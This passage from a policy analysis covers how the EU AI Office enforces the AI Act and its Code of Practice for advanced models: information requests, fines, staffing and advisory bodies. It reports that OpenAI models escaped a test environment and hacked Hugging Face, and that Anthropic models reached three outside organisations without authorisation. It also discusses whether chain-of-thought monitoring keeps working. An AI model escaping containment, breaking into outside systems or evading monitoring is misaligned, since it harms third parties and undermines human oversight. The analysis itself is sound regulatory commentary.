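A company that signed the Code is in a weaker position than one that did not if neither had outsiders test its newest models for cyberattacks. The signatory has departed from Appendix 3.5 unless one of the two exceptions applies. If the AI Office asks about outside testing, the non-signatory can reply that Article 55 does not mention outsiders and that its own team's tests reflected the state of the art. The AI Office would then have to judge those tests on their merits, without an agreed standard.

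On most other questions the signatory has less work to do, because it can refer to documents that the AI Office already has and defend its conduct by the Code's standards. A non-signatory such as Meta has to explain its own methods and persuade the AI Office that they are adequate. The Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines for providers that companies outside the Code might face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about them. Virkkunen's decision to spare companies in close dialogue suggests that cooperation reduces the burden, although she didn't say whether those companies were signatories.

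The Commission can fine a company for infringing the Act, but breaking the Code is not in itself an offence. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

### The later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to press reports cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The German newspaper Rhein-Zeitung reported the requests on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

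Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the Commission's questions to the two companies.

Commitment 9 and Article 55(1)(c) cover only serious incidents, and companies can dispute what counts as serious. By asking how many incidents happened, the AI Office can learn about cases that a company decided not to report.

A signatory's incident report has to identify the victim and the harm. These details can also show where the EU was affected, which matters for jurisdiction because the Act defines a systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market.

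**Changes companies made to their risk assessment, security and safety practices.** Signatories should have recorded many of these changes in their updated Frameworks and Model Reports. If a company describes a major change in its reply but updated neither document, the AI Office will have found a discrepancy without any testing.

The Code is weakest on **whether new models are becoming harder to monitor**. Developers often watch for bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, which works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. Commitment 5 mentions transparency into such reasoning only as an example of an emerging safeguard, and no clause requires a company to keep its models monitorable. The AI Office's best argument would be that a loss of monitorability undermines the justification in the Model Report, so the company must update the report.

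The companies may have a defence. Lawyers told reporters in October that the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8) does exclude research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But Article 55(1)(b) expressly includes systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which would have little effect if the Act covered nothing before release. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

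The second reading seems stronger for a company that already sells models with systemic risk, since it has a continuing duty to assess them. It is weaker for a model the company has never released. The dispute matters beyond these two cases because the Code contains several promises about unfinished models, including tests at trigger points and sandboxes. If the exemption covers everything before release, those promises still stand, but the AI Office can't fine companies for breaking them.

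Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

### From a question to a fine

The AI Office can take five main steps. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) matches the formal steps to the Act's articles.

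1. **Dialogue.** The AI Office discusses a company's practices with its staff, without using formal powers.
2. **Information request (Article 91).** The company must answer. If it doesn't, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for the silence alone, according to Euractiv.
3. **Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office tests the model itself or appoints independent experts, and the company must give them access.
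4. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
5. **Fine (Article 101).** The ceiling is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes.

The maximum fine is 3% of turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and €15 million for smaller ones. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

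An implementing regulation sets out the detailed procedure for evaluations and fines. It covers how companies must provide technical access and how the Commission chooses experts, and it lets companies see the case file and respond in writing to preliminary findings. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The power to appoint experts lets a small regulator use skills it doesn't have in-house.

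### Staff, pace and the Commission's answer

Published staff figures differ. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was expanding by 38. Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The figures may refer to different units or dates, but all put the number working on advanced models at a few dozen.

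That is enough to check some of the companies' tests but not to repeat them all. On the earlier rough estimate of 120 rounds of testing a year, repeating every round with three people working for 20 days each would take 7,200 working days, or about 33 people working full-time for a year. Retesting one model in four would take about eight people. Pour Demain found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

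Brando Benifei, Parliament's former lead negotiator, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU of the hack under the Act, so his complaint may be about the timing of the notification.

The European Commission defends its approach on its AI Act help pages. It calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice", says it has held them since 2025, and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. It also says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. Virkkunen has said the Commission is ready to take "all necessary steps", as quoted in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

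Dialogue is a sensible way to begin, because engineers can clear up in an afternoon a misunderstanding that would take weeks to resolve by formal letter. The AI Office also moved quickly for a regulator, using its power three weeks after gaining it. But the results of the dialogue are private, so outsiders can't tell whether a company changed a practice because the AI Office asked, or whether the AI Office let a weak practice pass. The provider workshops created a similar imbalance between companies and outsiders during the drafting. The formal requests are the first part of the supervision that outsiders have been able to follow.

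### Where researchers and nonprofits now have influence

Some of the people who wrote the safety chapter now advise the AI Office, which enforces it. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who serve for two years in a personal capacity. The Commission lists Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Matthias Samwald among them. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, as chair, and Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, as vice-chair.

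The panel advises on evaluation methods and on which models pose systemic risk, and it can alert the AI Office to a danger. Under Article 92, such an alert can be grounds for evaluating a model, and no nonprofit had a comparable power during the drafting.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, monitorability and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic cover two of these subjects. The panel may have suggested the question about monitoring, but its advice is not public, and the Commission could have chosen the same subjects for the meeting and for its own questions.

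Some panel members' other roles could affect its independence. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the members, co-founded Apollo Research, which would gain from stricter rules on outside testing. Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who is also listed as a member, is the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, a post the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least judge possible conflicts for themselves.

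The Advisory Forum represents wider interests, with 174 members from academia, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe. On 16 November they elected two co-chairs for two years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, deputy director of CDT Europe, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents commercial ones. CDT Europe had argued unsuccessfully for putting discrimination on the compulsory list. Lázaro Cabrera can now raise the subject with the AI Office directly, though the Forum only advises and covers the whole Act.

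Outside groups still apply pressure. In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, published an open letter to the EU's heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they asked for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if the information requests were not enough. They also asked the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed.

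Their most useful request was for the capacity to verify companies' claims, for example about computing power and test results. They argued, largely correctly, that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. A signatory chooses its safety margin, runs the benchmarks that can exempt it from outside testing, and draws the random samples for its Model Report. Checking computing power matters even more, because a company that understated it could keep a model below the threshold and escape Article 55 altogether. The AI Office already has the legal power to demand access to a model and test it, so it mainly lacks people, equipment and methods.

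### Revising the Code

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of the Code as appropriate, particularly as technical standards emerge. There was no public sign of a review of the safety chapter by early December 2026. Not every change requires a review, since the AI Office can issue guidance on vague terms, much as the Commission's October report did for Commitment 8.

However, guidance can't easily add a duty that the Code lacks. A requirement to keep models monitorable would probably need new text, and so would firmer rules for models that a company runs only internally. But a review would give the companies another chance to ask for deletions, and Meta requested a revision in September 2025. Supporters of a strict Code therefore have a reason to wait until the AI Office has tested the present wording in a formal case.
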